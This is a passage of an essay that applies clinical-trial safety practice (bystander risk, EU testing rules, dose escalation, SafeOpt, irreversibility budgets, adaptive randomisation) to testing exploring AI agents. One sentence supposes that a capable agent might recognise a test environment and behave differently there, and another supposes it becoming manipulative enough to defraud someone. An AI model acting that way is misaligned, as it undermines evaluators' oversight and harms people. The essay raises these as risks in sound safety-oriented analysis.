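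SACHRP found that the American rules largely fail to address risks to people who are not research subjects. Researchers must report unexpected problems that involve risks to "subjects or others", and there are special rules for fetuses and newborns, but the criteria for approving a study mention only subjects. SACHRP nevertheless advised ethics committees to identify and reduce more than minimal risks to other people. Wikler (2020), in *Bystanders and ethical review of research*, argues against widening the committees' remit. SACHRP acknowledges concern about "mission creep" and suggests that committees rely on specialist bodies, such as a radiation safety committee, where an institution has them.

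SACHRP also suggests that committees consider how likely, serious and foreseeable a harm is, and how directly the research causes it. If a volunteer with an experimental infection passes it to a relative, the harm is direct. If the relative then has a rare reaction to a medicine for that infection, SACHRP would not count the reaction against the study.

Foreseeability is a weak test for a learning agent, since the worst traps may be ones that nobody has thought of. Developers can still foresee that there may be traps they can't name. Australian guidance on transplanting animal organs into people, which SACHRP quotes, deals better with unknown risks. Because a transplant might spread an unknown animal disease to the public, committees must consider how much about the risks is unknown.

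The most prominent dispute over limits concerned a plan to deliberately infect volunteers with the Zika virus. The volunteers could have passed it to others through sex, pregnancy or mosquitoes, according to UW Medicine's *Clinical trials' ethical liability*, and the National Institutes of Health put the study on hold. Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues, who served on the expert panel that reviewed the plan, wrote in *Bystander risk, social value, and ethics of human research* (2018) that existing oversight deals poorly with such risks. The panel proposed that researchers reduce the risk to third parties to "near-zero", because these people generally can't know about the risk, protect themselves from it or consent to it.

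Isolating volunteers while they are contagious is one way to protect their neighbours from infection. *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* notes that isolation is a considerable burden on volunteers, but unlike their neighbours, they agreed to take part. A developer can similarly keep an agent away from outside systems while it tries actions whose effects nobody understands, although the agent will then learn less about the real world.

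At the OHRP workshop, the bioethicist Holly Fernandez Lynch spoke in favour of a looser limit of "reasonable" risk, a standard familiar from American injury law. It suits driving and other ordinary activities whose risk can't be near zero. But if what is reasonable depends on the benefits, a large benefit to future users could justify a large risk to a stranger. The stricter limit therefore seems better for irreversible harm.

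Steel argues that researchers couldn't ask everyone affected for consent, since almost every study affects large numbers of people, if only by making it harder to park. He also doesn't think people have a general right to refuse risks. Suppose that driving away slightly endangers a pedestrian, while staying at home slightly increases the chance that the floor collapses onto the neighbour below. If the pedestrian and the neighbour could each veto the risk to themselves, the driver could neither leave nor stay.

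Steel thinks a community gives permission mainly through democratic law, so researchers who follow the law of a legitimate state already have that permission. This works fairly well for a trial in one town, but an email agent can harm people in countries whose laws its operator has never consulted. Organisations can also be bystanders, as some AI evaluations in 2026 showed.

### Experiments that escape review

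In *Towards a research ethics of real-world experimentation with emerging technology*, Mollen (2024) objects that academic and publicly funded researchers usually face outside ethics review when they experiment on the public, while companies and police forces often don't, even when they run much the same experiments.

Mollen considers whether differences in risk, setting, aims or professional duties could justify this unequal treatment. The Uber crash shows that unreviewed research can kill people. Both kinds of researcher work in public places, and their aims overlap, because universities also develop products and companies also study social problems. Mollen is unconvinced by the argument that scientists have special professional duties, but admits that the question isn't settled.

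Unequal rules also let researchers move the sensitive part of a project to an institution that faces fewer of them, which Mollen calls regulatory arbitrage. In a well-known case, Facebook changed the share of positive and negative posts that some users saw, without their knowledge, to find out whether this affected what they wrote. Researchers at Cornell University worked with the resulting data, and Cornell's ethics committee decided that it didn't need to review the study because the data already existed. Mollen doesn't accuse the Cornell researchers of evading review, but others could deliberately avoid it in the same way. Mollen's argument concerns moves between institutions, but a developer could also take a test to whichever country has the most lenient rules.

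As Mollen concedes, there is little evidence that ethics rules reduce harm, and equal treatment could also mean relaxing the rules for universities. The case for raising standards therefore has to rest on the danger to the people involved, which seems reason enough when an experiment could kill someone.

### European rules for tests in the real world

Articles 60 and 61 of the European Union's AI Act apply several clinical-trial protections to companies that test "high-risk" AI systems on real people before the systems go on the market. High-risk uses include hiring, education and policing. The July 2026 amendments left Article 61 unchanged and extended Article 60 to AI in another group of regulated products, including medical devices, whose own testing rules still apply.

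Under the amended AI Act, as set out in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the provider, usually the developer, must send a test plan to a national authority. If the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the plan counts as approved wherever national law recognises approval by silence. Article 60 leaves any ethical review to other laws, so if no other law requires one, a company could start a test that nobody outside it has examined. The test can last six months and can be extended once by up to six more.

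Subjects must give informed consent and may withdraw without giving a reason. Police tests are exempt from the consent requirement if seeking consent would make the test impossible, but then the test must not affect the subjects negatively. Article 61 lists what subjects must be told beforehand, including the "possible inconvenience" of taking part. It doesn't mention the risk of injury or death, which consent information for a drug trial would normally cover. Subjects must consent before "their participation", so the requirement doesn't obviously protect a passing pedestrian.

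Article 60 also requires that people can effectively reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations or decisions, which makes the omission easier to understand. Whether the hospital's program meets this condition depends on what has to be reversible. If the condition covers only the output, almost any system that advises a human will pass, because the human can disregard the advice. That offers little protection, given how many excessive actions people approved in Yan's experiment. If the condition also covers the consequences, it rules out testing an agent that explores irreversible actions, since nobody can reverse the effects of a fatal dose. The second reading protects people better, but it would also forbid tests of a drug recommender that might save lives.

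After a serious incident, the provider must report it and take immediate steps to limit the harm. It must suspend or end the test only if it can't take those steps, and a suspension lasts until it can. The provider is also liable under existing law for "any damage" the test causes, which could help an injured bystander as well as a subject.

The amendments also created Article 60a for a separate group of products that includes cars, trains and aircraft, and they moved machinery into that group. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lets each member state decide whether to allow real-world tests of AI in these products, and requires it to adopt its own framework if it does. The frameworks must include most of the protections in Article 60, such as consent, withdrawal and liability, but they don't have to include the condition on reversing and disregarding outputs.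 That condition might have blocked road tests altogether, because a collision can't be reversed. But it is now missing for some of the machines most likely to kill a bystander, and a developer can look for the member state with the easiest framework.

The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The extended testing rules have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*. The main requirements for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. The provisions that classify systems as high-risk are also delayed, so companies may be able to argue that the testing rules do not bind them yet.

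### Products that change every day

Companies constantly change their products without asking their users. Linnet Taylor's *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation* (Issues in Science and Technology) describes software in "continual beta", which lets its makers observe people using it in real time. Taylor regards this as experimenting on the public without safeguards. A company could reply that if an ordinary update needs no consent, an exploring agent shouldn't need it either.

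This objection has some merit. A company that gives an untested update to all of its 100 million users puts far more people at risk than one that first tries it on 1% of them, but only the second looks like an experiment. If only the second company has to ask for consent, the rules discourage companies from testing whether their updates are safe.

The usual answer is that the need for consent depends on the size and permanence of the possible harm. If a new button confuses people, they lose a few seconds and the company can bring back the old one tomorrow. That seems mostly right, but probability matters too, because every driver exposes pedestrians to a tiny risk of death without asking them. The Facebook study also caused an outcry although it probably did most users little harm, which suggests that people object to secret attempts to manipulate them as well.

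If new software for a car could kill people, the danger is the same whether the company calls it an update or an experiment. The company can ask its customers whether they accept the risk, but it can't ask pedestrians, so it can protect them only by keeping the risk very low.

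## Starting small and raising exposure in steps

Researchers who give a new drug to people for the first time keep the risk low by starting with a small dose in one person. They raise the dose, and the number of people who take it, only if the earlier subjects are not seriously harmed. This procedure, called dose escalation, suits an exploring agent because nobody has to know in advance how much exposure is dangerous. But it relies on small exposures producing a warning that people notice in time. In two well-known trials, researchers either got no such warning or acted on it too late.

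### The first person and the first dose

To choose a starting dose, researchers usually find the highest dose that did no visible harm in animals, convert it to a human equivalent and divide it by a safety factor. Under the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks*, this factor should reflect how new the drug is, whether its effects are irreversible and how they change with the dose. Researchers should also estimate the smallest dose likely to have any effect in people, partly from tests on human cells. If animals tolerated the equivalent of 100 mg and the safety factor is 10, the calculation gives a first dose of 10 mg. But if human cells respond at the equivalent of 1 mg, a cautious researcher would start nearer to 1 mg.

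Subjects join in small groups called cohorts. One person in each cohort normally takes the drug before the others, often alongside someone who takes a placebo. Staff watch for reactions and review the results before treating the rest. The next cohort gets a higher dose only after researchers have reviewed the results so far. In a trial with healthy volunteers, dosing should stop if even one person has a serious reaction that the drug may have caused. If the protocol allows it, researchers can extend a review when the results worry them, but they need new approval to shorten one.

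### The 3+3 rule

Most early cancer trials have used a simpler rule called 3+3. They enrol patients for whom other treatments have failed, and look for the highest dose these patients can tolerate, on the assumption that a stronger dose also works better. Jaki, Clive and Weir (2013), in *Principles of dose finding studies in cancer*, trace the rule to a course held in Brussels in 1972. They cite a finding that 96.7% of the phase 1 cancer trials published in 2007 and 2008 used it. The rule works like this:

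1. Treat three patients at the current dose, one at a time, at least a week apart.
2. If none of them suffers serious harm, raise the dose for the next three.
3. If two or three of them do, stop.
4. If exactly one does, treat three more patients at the same dose. Raise the dose if all three are unharmed, and otherwise stop.

If a dose seriously harms each patient with probability *p*, the chance that the trial passes it and moves on to the next is

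$$(1-p)^3 + 3p(1-p)^2 \cdot (1-p)^3$$

The first term is the chance that the first three patients are all unharmed. The second is the chance that exactly one of them is harmed and the next three are not.

| Patients the dose seriously harms | First three unharmed | One harmed, next three unharmed | Dose passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.91 |
| 30% | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.49 |
| 50% | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.17 |

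Chow, Santana-Davila and colleagues (2017), in *A phase I study of pazopanib in combination with escalating doses*, reported the same totals for a trial of a cancer drug combined with radioactive iodine. The first patient developed an irregular heartbeat and severe fatigue, so they expanded the first cohort from three patients to six. After more side effects and slow recruitment, they abandoned the combination without raising the dose.

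A dose that seriously harms half of all patients passes about one time in six. The rule also lets a trial continue after one patient in six is harmed. That may be acceptable when the harm is a low blood count in someone who has run out of other treatments, but it would be a terrible rule for deaths among healthy people. If researchers required six unharmed subjects in a row, doses that harm 10%, 30% and 50% of people would pass with probabilities of 0.53, 0.12 and 0.02.

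### Learning from every dose

The 3+3 rule does not use results from other doses, and a single cohort provides very little information. Jaki and colleagues note that if one of three patients suffers serious harm, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 0.8% to 90.6%.

In the continual reassessment method, researchers use all the results so far to choose the next dose. They start with a target risk and a model in which harm becomes more likely as the dose rises. After each patient or cohort, they update the model and give the next one the dose whose estimated risk is closest to the target.

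In a simplified example, the target is 25% and researchers consider two risk curves equally likely:

| Dose | Risk if the drug is mild | Risk if the drug is harsh |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 10% |
| Middle | 10% | 25% |
| High | 25% | 50% |

Suppose three patients take the low dose and three take the middle dose, and all six are unharmed. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the drug is harsh falls from 50% to

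$$\frac{0.9^3 \times 0.75^3}{0.9^3 \times 0.75^3 + 0.95^3 \times 0.9^3} \approx 0.33$$

The estimated risk is then about 15% at the middle dose and 33% at the high dose. Since 33% is closer to 25%, the method moves up to the high dose.

Escalation with overdose control is more cautious. It assigns the highest dose whose probability of exceeding the target risk is below a limit, often 25%. In the example, the high dose has a 33% chance of exceeding the target, so the next cohort gets the middle dose again. If those three patients are also unharmed, the chance falls to 22% and the trial can move up to the high dose.

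Jaki and colleagues report that Bayesian methods of this kind treat 55% of patients at the best dose, compared with 35% under the 3+3 rule. Yet only 20 of 1,235 phase 1 cancer trials in one survey had used them, perhaps because the older rule is easy to explain. The improvement also depends on a reasonable model. If a drug were harmless up to the middle dose and killed nine patients in ten at the high dose, neither curve in the example would describe it, and both methods would eventually recommend the high dose.

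### London, 2006

On 13 March 2006, staff at a research unit in London infused six healthy men with TGN1412, an antibody designed to stimulate immune cells. They gave the first infusion at 08:00 and the sixth at 09:00, according to the Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007). The men fell ill within one to two hours of their infusions, and by midnight all six needed intensive care. Their immune cells had released large amounts of signalling proteins, a reaction called a cytokine storm.

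The last man received the drug before the first fell ill. If staff had waited until the afternoon to treat a second person, the drug would probably have injured one man instead of six. In a letter on the company's notepaper, an immunologist had told the ethics committee beforehand that the risk of this type of reaction was low but not zero. Neither the committee nor the regulator's medical assessor questioned the dosing schedule.

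The starting dose was also less cautious than it looked. The company had derived it from a dose that did no apparent harm in animals, but an official inquiry led by Gordon Duff calculated that it would occupy about 86% to 91% of the drug's targets on human cells. A later laboratory method, described in *Toward experimental assessment of receptor occupancy*, gave about 45% to 80%, still far more than a minimal dose would occupy. The review *TGN1412* lists another missed clue, a slight release of the same signalling proteins in monkeys.

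Duff's group recommended giving the first dose to one person and then waiting long enough for reactions to appear, as CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials* reported. The Royal Statistical Society went further and asked researchers to justify, in the protocol, how long they would wait between subjects. Europe's first guideline on such trials followed in 2007.

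### Rennes, 2016

BIA 10-2474 was a possible painkiller that blocked an enzyme called FAAH. Volunteers in Rennes had already taken lower doses when a new cohort began taking 50 mg a day in January 2016. Five volunteers ended up in hospital, and one died. D'Autume and Duhamel (2016) reported the official French inquiry in *Enquête sur des incidents graves*.

They found that the trial had moved from 20 mg to 50 mg before researchers had the previous cohort's data on how the drug behaved in the body. No one in the new cohort took the drug before the others. The protocol required researchers to suspend escalation if at least half of a cohort had severe reactions, but it set no threshold for serious ones, such as a reaction that put someone in hospital. It also had no rule for when to stop dosing within a cohort.

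The first volunteer went into hospital on Sunday 10 January. The next morning, staff gave the others their sixth dose as scheduled without checking how he was, although he had been there for more than ten hours and had got worse. D'Autume and Duhamel called this a major failing. They said the same of the staff's failure to tell the remaining volunteers what had happened and ask whether they still consented, and of the companies' failure to alert the health authority until Thursday. But they concluded that the protocol had broken no rule.

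Treating one person first would have helped only if that person had taken the drug for several days before the others started. The *Report by the Temporary Specialist Scientific Committee* (2016), commissioned by the French medicines agency ANSM, found that the enzyme had not fully recovered even 72 hours after a dose. The committee also suspected the drug had gradually built up in the brain, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Essai de Rennes l'ANSM confirme la toxicité inexpliquée de la molécule*.

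Animal data had suggested that blocking the enzyme completely would take 10 to 40 mg, but 5 mg blocked nearly all of it in the volunteers. The last cohort was therefore taking about ten times the dose needed for the intended effect. The committee concluded that the injuries involved more than blocking this enzyme, and suspected that the drug also acted on other enzymes that nobody had tested it against. Companies had already tested other FAAH blockers in people, and their good safety record had given false reassurance. American regulators later found that the toxicity was unique to this drug, as CenterWatch's *FDA finds U.S. drugs related to French BIA 10-2474* reported.

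The European Medicines Agency's 2017 revision of its guideline took effect in February 2018, according to *The Association for Human Pharmacology in the Pharmaceutical Industry London Meeting 2018*. The revised guideline extends the practice of treating one person first to cohorts that take repeated doses. Researchers must also set a maximum exposure and consider the dose at which the drug fully blocks its target, since a higher dose would bring no further benefit. Under the new rule on serious reactions, the first hospital admission in Rennes would have stopped the dosing at once.

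### Algorithms that widen a safe set

SafeOpt, an algorithm that Sui and colleagues proposed in 2015, automates a form of escalation. The agent starts with a few actions that people already know are safe, and adds others only when its results suggest they are safe too. SafeOpt is designed to avoid unsafe trials altogether, and *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (2021) describes it as the first algorithm of its type.

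Let *f*(*x*) be the safety margin at dose *x*, for instance how far a patient's liver readings stay from a dangerous level. The dose is safe if *f*(*x*) is at least 0. Much like Plaut and colleagues' local generalisation, SafeOpt assumes that similar doses have similar margins:

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le L\,|x - x'|$$

This is the smoothness assumption, and the designer has to choose the constant *L*. One step of the algorithm then goes as follows:

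1. From all the measurements so far, the agent calculates a range that very probably contains the true margin at each dose. Call the lower end of this range *l*(*x*).
2. It adds every dose *x′* for which some dose *x* already in the safe set satisfies *l*(*x*) − *L*|*x* − *x′*| ≥ 0.
3. Within the enlarged set, it picks out the doses that might be the best and those whose results might let the set grow further.
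4. It tries whichever of these it is most uncertain about, and measures the result.

Suppose *L* is 0.1 per mg and the margin at 10 mg is at least 0.5. The agent can then treat doses up to 15 mg as safe. If it tries 15 mg and finds a margin of at least 0.3, the limit rises to 18 mg. But if the margin really falls by 0.2 per mg, it could be −0.5 at 15 mg, and the first patient to take that dose would be harmed.

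Engineers have mostly used the method for machines. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) adapts it to tune the controls of a small four-rotor aircraft. This version doesn't need a value for *L*, but it still relies on a statistical model of how performance varies between similar settings.

When actions change the agent's situation, the agent might reach a safe position that it cannot leave. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) adds a state to the safe set only if the agent can reach it safely and return. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) extends this to environments where the same action can have different results. Its agent keeps a pessimistic set of states that should be safe on cautious assumptions, and an optimistic set of states that might be safe. Both sets exclude states from which the agent could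 not safely return. This should keep the agent from getting stuck as long as its assumptions about the environment are right.

Trial researchers make a similar assumption, that a drug's effects change smoothly with dose. Under the European guideline, the size of a dose increase should depend on how steeply the effects rise and on whether staff can detect harm before it becomes irreversible. The effect of BIA 10-2474 rose unusually steeply, from almost no blockage of its target enzyme to almost complete blockage within a narrow range of concentrations.

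SafeOpt's assumption that similar actions carry similar risks is harder to apply to software. Drug doses can be compared by size, but a command to delete the folder "temp" differs by only a few letters from a command to delete "templates", which could do far more harm. SafeOpt also needs a measurement of how close each action came to causing harm. If the agent learns only whether each patient lived or died, a run of survivors doesn't show how close the next dose is to a lethal one.

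### Four stages for an agent

An operator can still raise an agent's exposure in steps by restricting what its mistakes can affect. For an email agent, the stages might be:

| Stage | What the agent does | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Answers invented messages | Nothing outside, but the tests may be unrealistic |
| Sealed test environment | Works on a copy of a real inbox with no outside connection | The seal may fail |
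| Reversible live actions | Labels, archives and drafts messages in the real inbox | Someone may miss a message, or the undo may fail |
| A few irreversible actions | Sends a limited number of messages | It may leak data or mislead someone |

Before each stage, the operator should decide how many actions the agent will take, how long to wait for delayed effects, and which results would send it back a stage. The operator should also update one copy of the agent before the rest. If a company updates 1,000 copies at once, it repeats the London trial's schedule on a larger scale.

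For the third stage, operators need a dependable way to undo actions. *Parallax* (Fokou, 2026) proposes that a separate process, which the agent can't modify, should save the existing state before any destructive action. But when Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded runs in which agents had added text to files 59 times, only 15 of those actions met their conditions for a private copy that could be restored. The other 44 would belong in a later stage or need someone's approval.

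### A budget for irreversible actions

In March 2026, Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposed an "irreversibility budget" for military AI agents. Each tool call *a* gets a score ι(*a*) from 0 to 1, and the scores add up:

$$I_C(t) = \sum_{j=1}^{t} \iota(a_j)$$

When the total reaches the commander's limit, the agent must pause until a person authorises it to continue. This addresses a weakness of checking actions one at a time, which is that many small steps can together commit an operator to something nobody approved. A group of agents also has a shared limit. In Sahoo's worked scenario, eight surveillance drones have a limit of 5 each but a shared limit of 25. Nobody has yet shown that the proposal works outside that scenario.

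If the agent stops only once the total has reached 5, a drone at 4.9 can still take an action that scores 1, which brings its total to 5.9. Sahoo also wants agents to present their planned actions with projected scores, which would let an operator catch such an overshoot in advance. The cap of 1 on each action's score is a harder problem, because firing a missile would add no more to the total than ten minor manoeuvres that score 0.1 each.

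In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi (2026) used dollar amounts instead of scores in a simulation of 50 purchasing agents. Each agent could place orders of up to $50,000, and their owner was willing to risk $250,000 in total. When a supplier's prices jumped, many agents bought at once. Each order passed its own check, but the combined orders exceeded the owner's limit in all 300 runs, averaging 2.4 times that limit.

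A shared ledger prevented this. Before each order, software outside the agent's control reserved 52% of the price, an estimate of the loss that would remain in a bad case after cancellations and refunds. It refused any order that would take the total over $250,000. Losses stayed within the limit in all 300 runs, but the software refused 86% of the orders during the rush. With a circuit breaker that halted the agents once losses reached the limit, a delay in reporting let losses reach 2.2 times the limit, because the breaker reacted only after the money was gone.

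The ledger is only as good as its prices. Mohammadi found that real losses could still exceed the limit if someone mislabelled an action, or if one event made many losses worse together. Deaths are harder to price than orders, so an operator might prefer to budget probabilities. If action *i* causes irreversible harm with probability at most *pᵢ*, then

$$P(\text{at least one harm}) \le \sum_i p_i$$

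A total risk budget of 1% would allow 100 actions with a risk of 1 in 10,000 each, even if the harms are correlated. It wouldn't limit how many people a single failure could hurt, and the operator would still need evidence that the risk per action is that low.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent has taken *n* independent actions without causing harm. If each action had a probability *p* of causing harm, the chance of such a record would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest risk that the record leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

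$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation is good once *n* is above about 30. For smaller numbers the table uses the exact equation.

| Actions without harm | Risk per action could still be |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

So an operator who wants to show that the risk is no higher than 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000 clean actions. Mohammadi's 300 clean runs are consistent with a failure rate as high as about 1%. Mohammadi gives 1.3%, using a slightly different formula.

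This makes it difficult to expand the use of irreversible actions based on their own record. After 3,000 actions without harm, the risk could still be 1 in 1,000. At that rate, an operator who wants to expect no more than 0.1 harmful events in the next stage can allow only 100 more actions before the next review. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from stages in which mistakes can be undone, and the operator also needs some argument that the agent will behave the same way later.

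The actions must also be independent and similar to those that come next. If 1,000 copies of an agent all handle the same misleading email correctly, that is closer to one test than to 1,000. Selection can also bias the evidence. If 20 developers each test an agent that causes harm in 1% of its actions, on average one of them will see 300 clean actions in a row. That developer may sincerely believe their agent is safer than the others.

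### Where small steps give no warning

Some harms appear only above a threshold, so smaller exposures look safe. In Mohammadi's simulation, checking each agent separately was enough to keep losses within the limit for a group of ten. Losses reached 2.4 times the limit with 50 agents and 48 times with 1,000, although no single agent behaved differently. An operator who tested ten agents and then released 1,000 would have had no warning. Smaller steps would help here, because the losses grow with the size of the group. They wouldn't help if one more step turned no harm into a catastrophe.

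Escalation can also fail when harm is delayed, because researchers raise the dose before the earlier subjects fall ill. Suppose a dose eventually kills half of those who take it, after an exponentially distributed delay averaging ten days, and researchers wait two days between cohorts. On average, only about 18% of the deaths in one cohort will have happened when the next cohort gets its dose. The chance that all three subjects in a cohort still seem fine at that point is about 75%, compared with 12.5% if the drug killed immediately.

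Researchers can wait longer before raising the dose, or they can give less weight to subjects they have observed only briefly, as one extension of the continual reassessment method does. Both approaches require some idea of how long harm might take to appear. Fialuridine took weeks to cause liver failure, and data leaked by an email agent might cause harm only when a criminal uses it a year later.

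The third difficulty, which hardly arises with drugs, is that a learning agent changes. Fifty milligrams of a drug is the same substance next month. But an email agent allowed to send ten messages a day might write clumsy ones at first and later become persuasive enough to talk someone into transferring their savings. The possible harm would be much greater under the same limit. A more capable agent might also recognise a test environment and behave differently there.

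*Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (2024) adapts SafeOpt to changing conditions by adding an allowance for how much they may have changed. That could work for gradual change, but an update can suddenly improve an agent's abilities. A more practical precaution is to keep the agent unchanged while it takes irreversible actions, let a separate copy learn from the results, and send the new version back through the earlier stages before it replaces the old one. How much weight to give the old version's record is a matter of judgment. Correcting a date format probably changes little, but a new underlying model may have as little in common with the old one as BIA 10-2474 had with the safer drugs in its class.

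## How to divide trials between a better and a worse option

Dose escalation shows roughly how much of a new drug people can tolerate, but not whether the drug works better than the usual one. To find that out, researchers have to give each drug to some patients and compare the results, and one group often turns out to have had the worse treatment. Researchers can keep the groups the same size throughout, or use adaptive allocation to give more patients whichever drug is doing better so far.

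### Three ways to assign the next patient

Equal randomisation gives each patient the same chance of getting either treatment, whatever happened to earlier patients. The simplest method is to toss a coin for each patient. Over 200 patients, this usually puts between 86 and 114 on each treatment. Researchers who want the groups closer in size can randomise in blocks. For example, in every block of four patients, two get each treatment, in random order.

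The play-the-winner rule responds to results. If a patient recovers, the next one gets the same treatment, and if not, the next one gets the other. But doctors can predict each assignment, and may hold back a patient they would rather not put on that treatment. A randomised version makes this harder by using an urn of coloured balls:

1. Start with one ball for each treatment.
2. Draw a ball at random, give the patient that treatment and put the ball back.
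3. If the patient does well, add a ball for the same treatment. If not, add a ball for the other one.

Suppose the first patient draws treatment A and survives. The urn then holds two A balls and one B ball. The second patient has a 1/3 chance of drawing B, draws it and dies, so the urn then holds three A balls and one B ball. The third patient's chance of drawing B is 1/4. If that patient and everyone after them draw A and survive, the chance falls to 1/5 for the fourth patient and 1/13 for the twelfth.

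Thompson sampling is the modern name for Thompson's 1933 rule, which matches the odds of getting the new treatment to the chance that it is better (0.8 in the small case worked earlier). The rule can swing a long way on little evidence, so some trialists temper it. If *P* is the chance that the new treatment is better, one version uses

$$\frac{\sqrt{P}}{\sqrt{P}+\sqrt{1-P}}$$

which turns 0.8 into 0.67.

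In *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (2023), Robertson, Lee and colleagues compared these rules in 10,000 simulated trials. Each trial had 200 patients and two treatments, with success rates of 25% and 35%.

| Rule | Expected successes | Average surplus on the better treatment | Chance that the worse treatment gets over 20 more patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 60 | 0 | 6.9% |
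| Randomised play-the-winner | 61 | 14 | 1.1% |
| Tempered Thompson sampling | 64 | 74 | 8.5% |
| Thompson sampling | 65 | 95 | 13.7% |
| Always the better treatment | 70 | 200 | 0% |

Thompson sampling achieves half of the ten extra successes that would come from knowing in advance which treatment is better. But in about one trial in seven, clearly more patients get the worse treatment, and in the worst 2.5% of trials no more than nine of the 200 patients get the better one. This can happen when the better treatment does badly at first and Thompson sampling then seldom tries it again. Such imbalances are most likely when the treatments are nearly equal, which is also when getting the worse one does the least harm. With success rates of 25% and 45%, Robertson and colleagues found that Thompson sampling favoured the worse treatment less often than assigning patients by coin toss did.

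### Twelve babies in Michigan

The urn's best-known use was in a trial of extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) for newborns whose lungs were failing. An ECMO machine pumps blood out of the body, adds oxygen and returns it, which gives the lungs time to recover. A trial in the 1970s had found that it did not help adults. Truog writes in *Ethical Conflicts in Randomized Controlled Trials* that the surgeon Robert Bartlett then had very impressive results with newborns, but paediatricians were reluctant to adopt the machine without more convincing evidence.

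*Extracorporeal circulation in neonatal respiratory failure* (Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues, 1985) reported a trial of 12 babies at high risk of death. Urn randomization assigned one baby to conventional treatment, and that baby died. The other 11 received ECMO and survived.

The conventional group consisted of a single baby, so the result was not decisive even though it had no exceptions. One death in one patient is compatible with a survival rate as high as 95%. Suppose the two treatments were equally good and exactly one of the 12 babies was going to die. The chance that this baby would be the one on conventional treatment is 1 in 12, or about 8%. (This calculation ignores the way earlier results affected later assignments.) Suppose instead that the trial had put six babies in each group, and all six on conventional treatment had died while the others lived. Five more babies would have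 died, but the evidence would have been far stronger, because the corresponding chance would have been 1 in 924.

The design made a lopsided split likely. If ECMO always worked and conventional treatment never did, the urn would assign at most one of 12 babies to conventional treatment in 32% of trials. In those trials, the rule would spare babies the worse treatment, as intended, but sceptical doctors would have almost no conventionally treated babies to compare with the rest.

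### Boston and Britain

After heavy criticism of the Michigan trial, doctors in Boston ran another trial in two stages (Ware, 1989, *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit*). Babies had equal odds of either treatment until four had died in one group. After that, every baby got the treatment with fewer deaths.

In the first stage, four of the ten babies on conventional treatment died, and none of the nine on ECMO did. The next 20 babies all received ECMO, and one died. Ware concluded that ECMO improves survival, by at least 13 percentage points at 95% confidence. A simpler test uses only the first stage and ignores the stopping rule. Under that test, if the treatments were equal, there would be a 5.4% chance of all four deaths occurring in the conventional group. So whether the result passed the usual 5% threshold depended on how the statistician accounted for the design. According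 to *Pediatric ECMO Research*, both American trials were controversial for how they randomised babies and obtained consent.

British doctors still disagreed about the evidence, and in the 1990s they ran a much larger trial with equal groups. The *UK collaborative randomised trial of neonatal extracorporeal membrane oxygenation* (1996) enrolled 185 babies from 55 hospitals. One group was referred to specialist ECMO centres, while the other stayed on conventional care. Clinica's *UK trial confirms validity of neonatal extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO)* reported that 68% of the first group survived, compared with 41% of the second, or roughly 30 deaths against 54 in groups of about 92. Britain then set up a national ECMO service.

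About 24 more babies therefore died in the conventional group. Anyone who found the American trials convincing could regard those deaths as avoidable. But survival with ECMO was well below the 28 out of 29 in Boston. The comparison isn't exact, because the British trial tested a policy of referring babies for ECMO and its babies may have been sicker. Still, the gap suggests that the small trials were a poor guide to how many babies would live.

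Macrae and Field (2016), in *Our study 20 years on*, write that American hospitals adopted ECMO rapidly, but the poor quality of the two American trials held back its wider use. A trial that gave only one baby the worse treatment may therefore have kept that treatment in use for many babies elsewhere. This is uncertain because there were also doubts about ECMO's cost, which a better first trial might not have removed.

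The Michigan trial also damaged the reputation of adaptive allocation. Trialists hardly used it for the next 20 years and opponents still cite the case, according to Robertson and colleagues, who object that it shows only how one urn rule performed in a tiny trial. Later researchers could ensure some patients in each group by adding a "burn-in", an initial period of equal randomisation.

### What a lopsided split costs

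The ECMO trials differed in too many ways to isolate the cost of an uneven split, but a calculation can do so. Suppose 40% of patients die on the worse drug and 20% on the better one. If 200 patients split equally, 60 of them are expected to die. The precision of the comparison depends on the variance of the estimated difference in death rates:

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{n_{\text{worse}}} + \frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{n_{\text{better}}}$$

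With 100 patients in each group, this variance is 0.004, and the trial has about an 89% chance of detecting the difference. If one patient gets the worse drug for every three who get the better one, the trial needs about 293 patients to reach the same variance, and about 73 of them are expected to die. The table compares these two splits with two others. Its last column assumes that everyone left over after a smaller trial gets the better drug.

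| Share on the worse drug | Patients needed | Patients on the worse drug | Deaths in the trial | Deaths among the same 293 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 198 | 109 | 61 | 80 |
| 50% | 200 | 100 | 60 | 79 |
| 46% | 204 | 95 | 60 | 78 |
| 25% | 293 | 73 | 73 | 73 |

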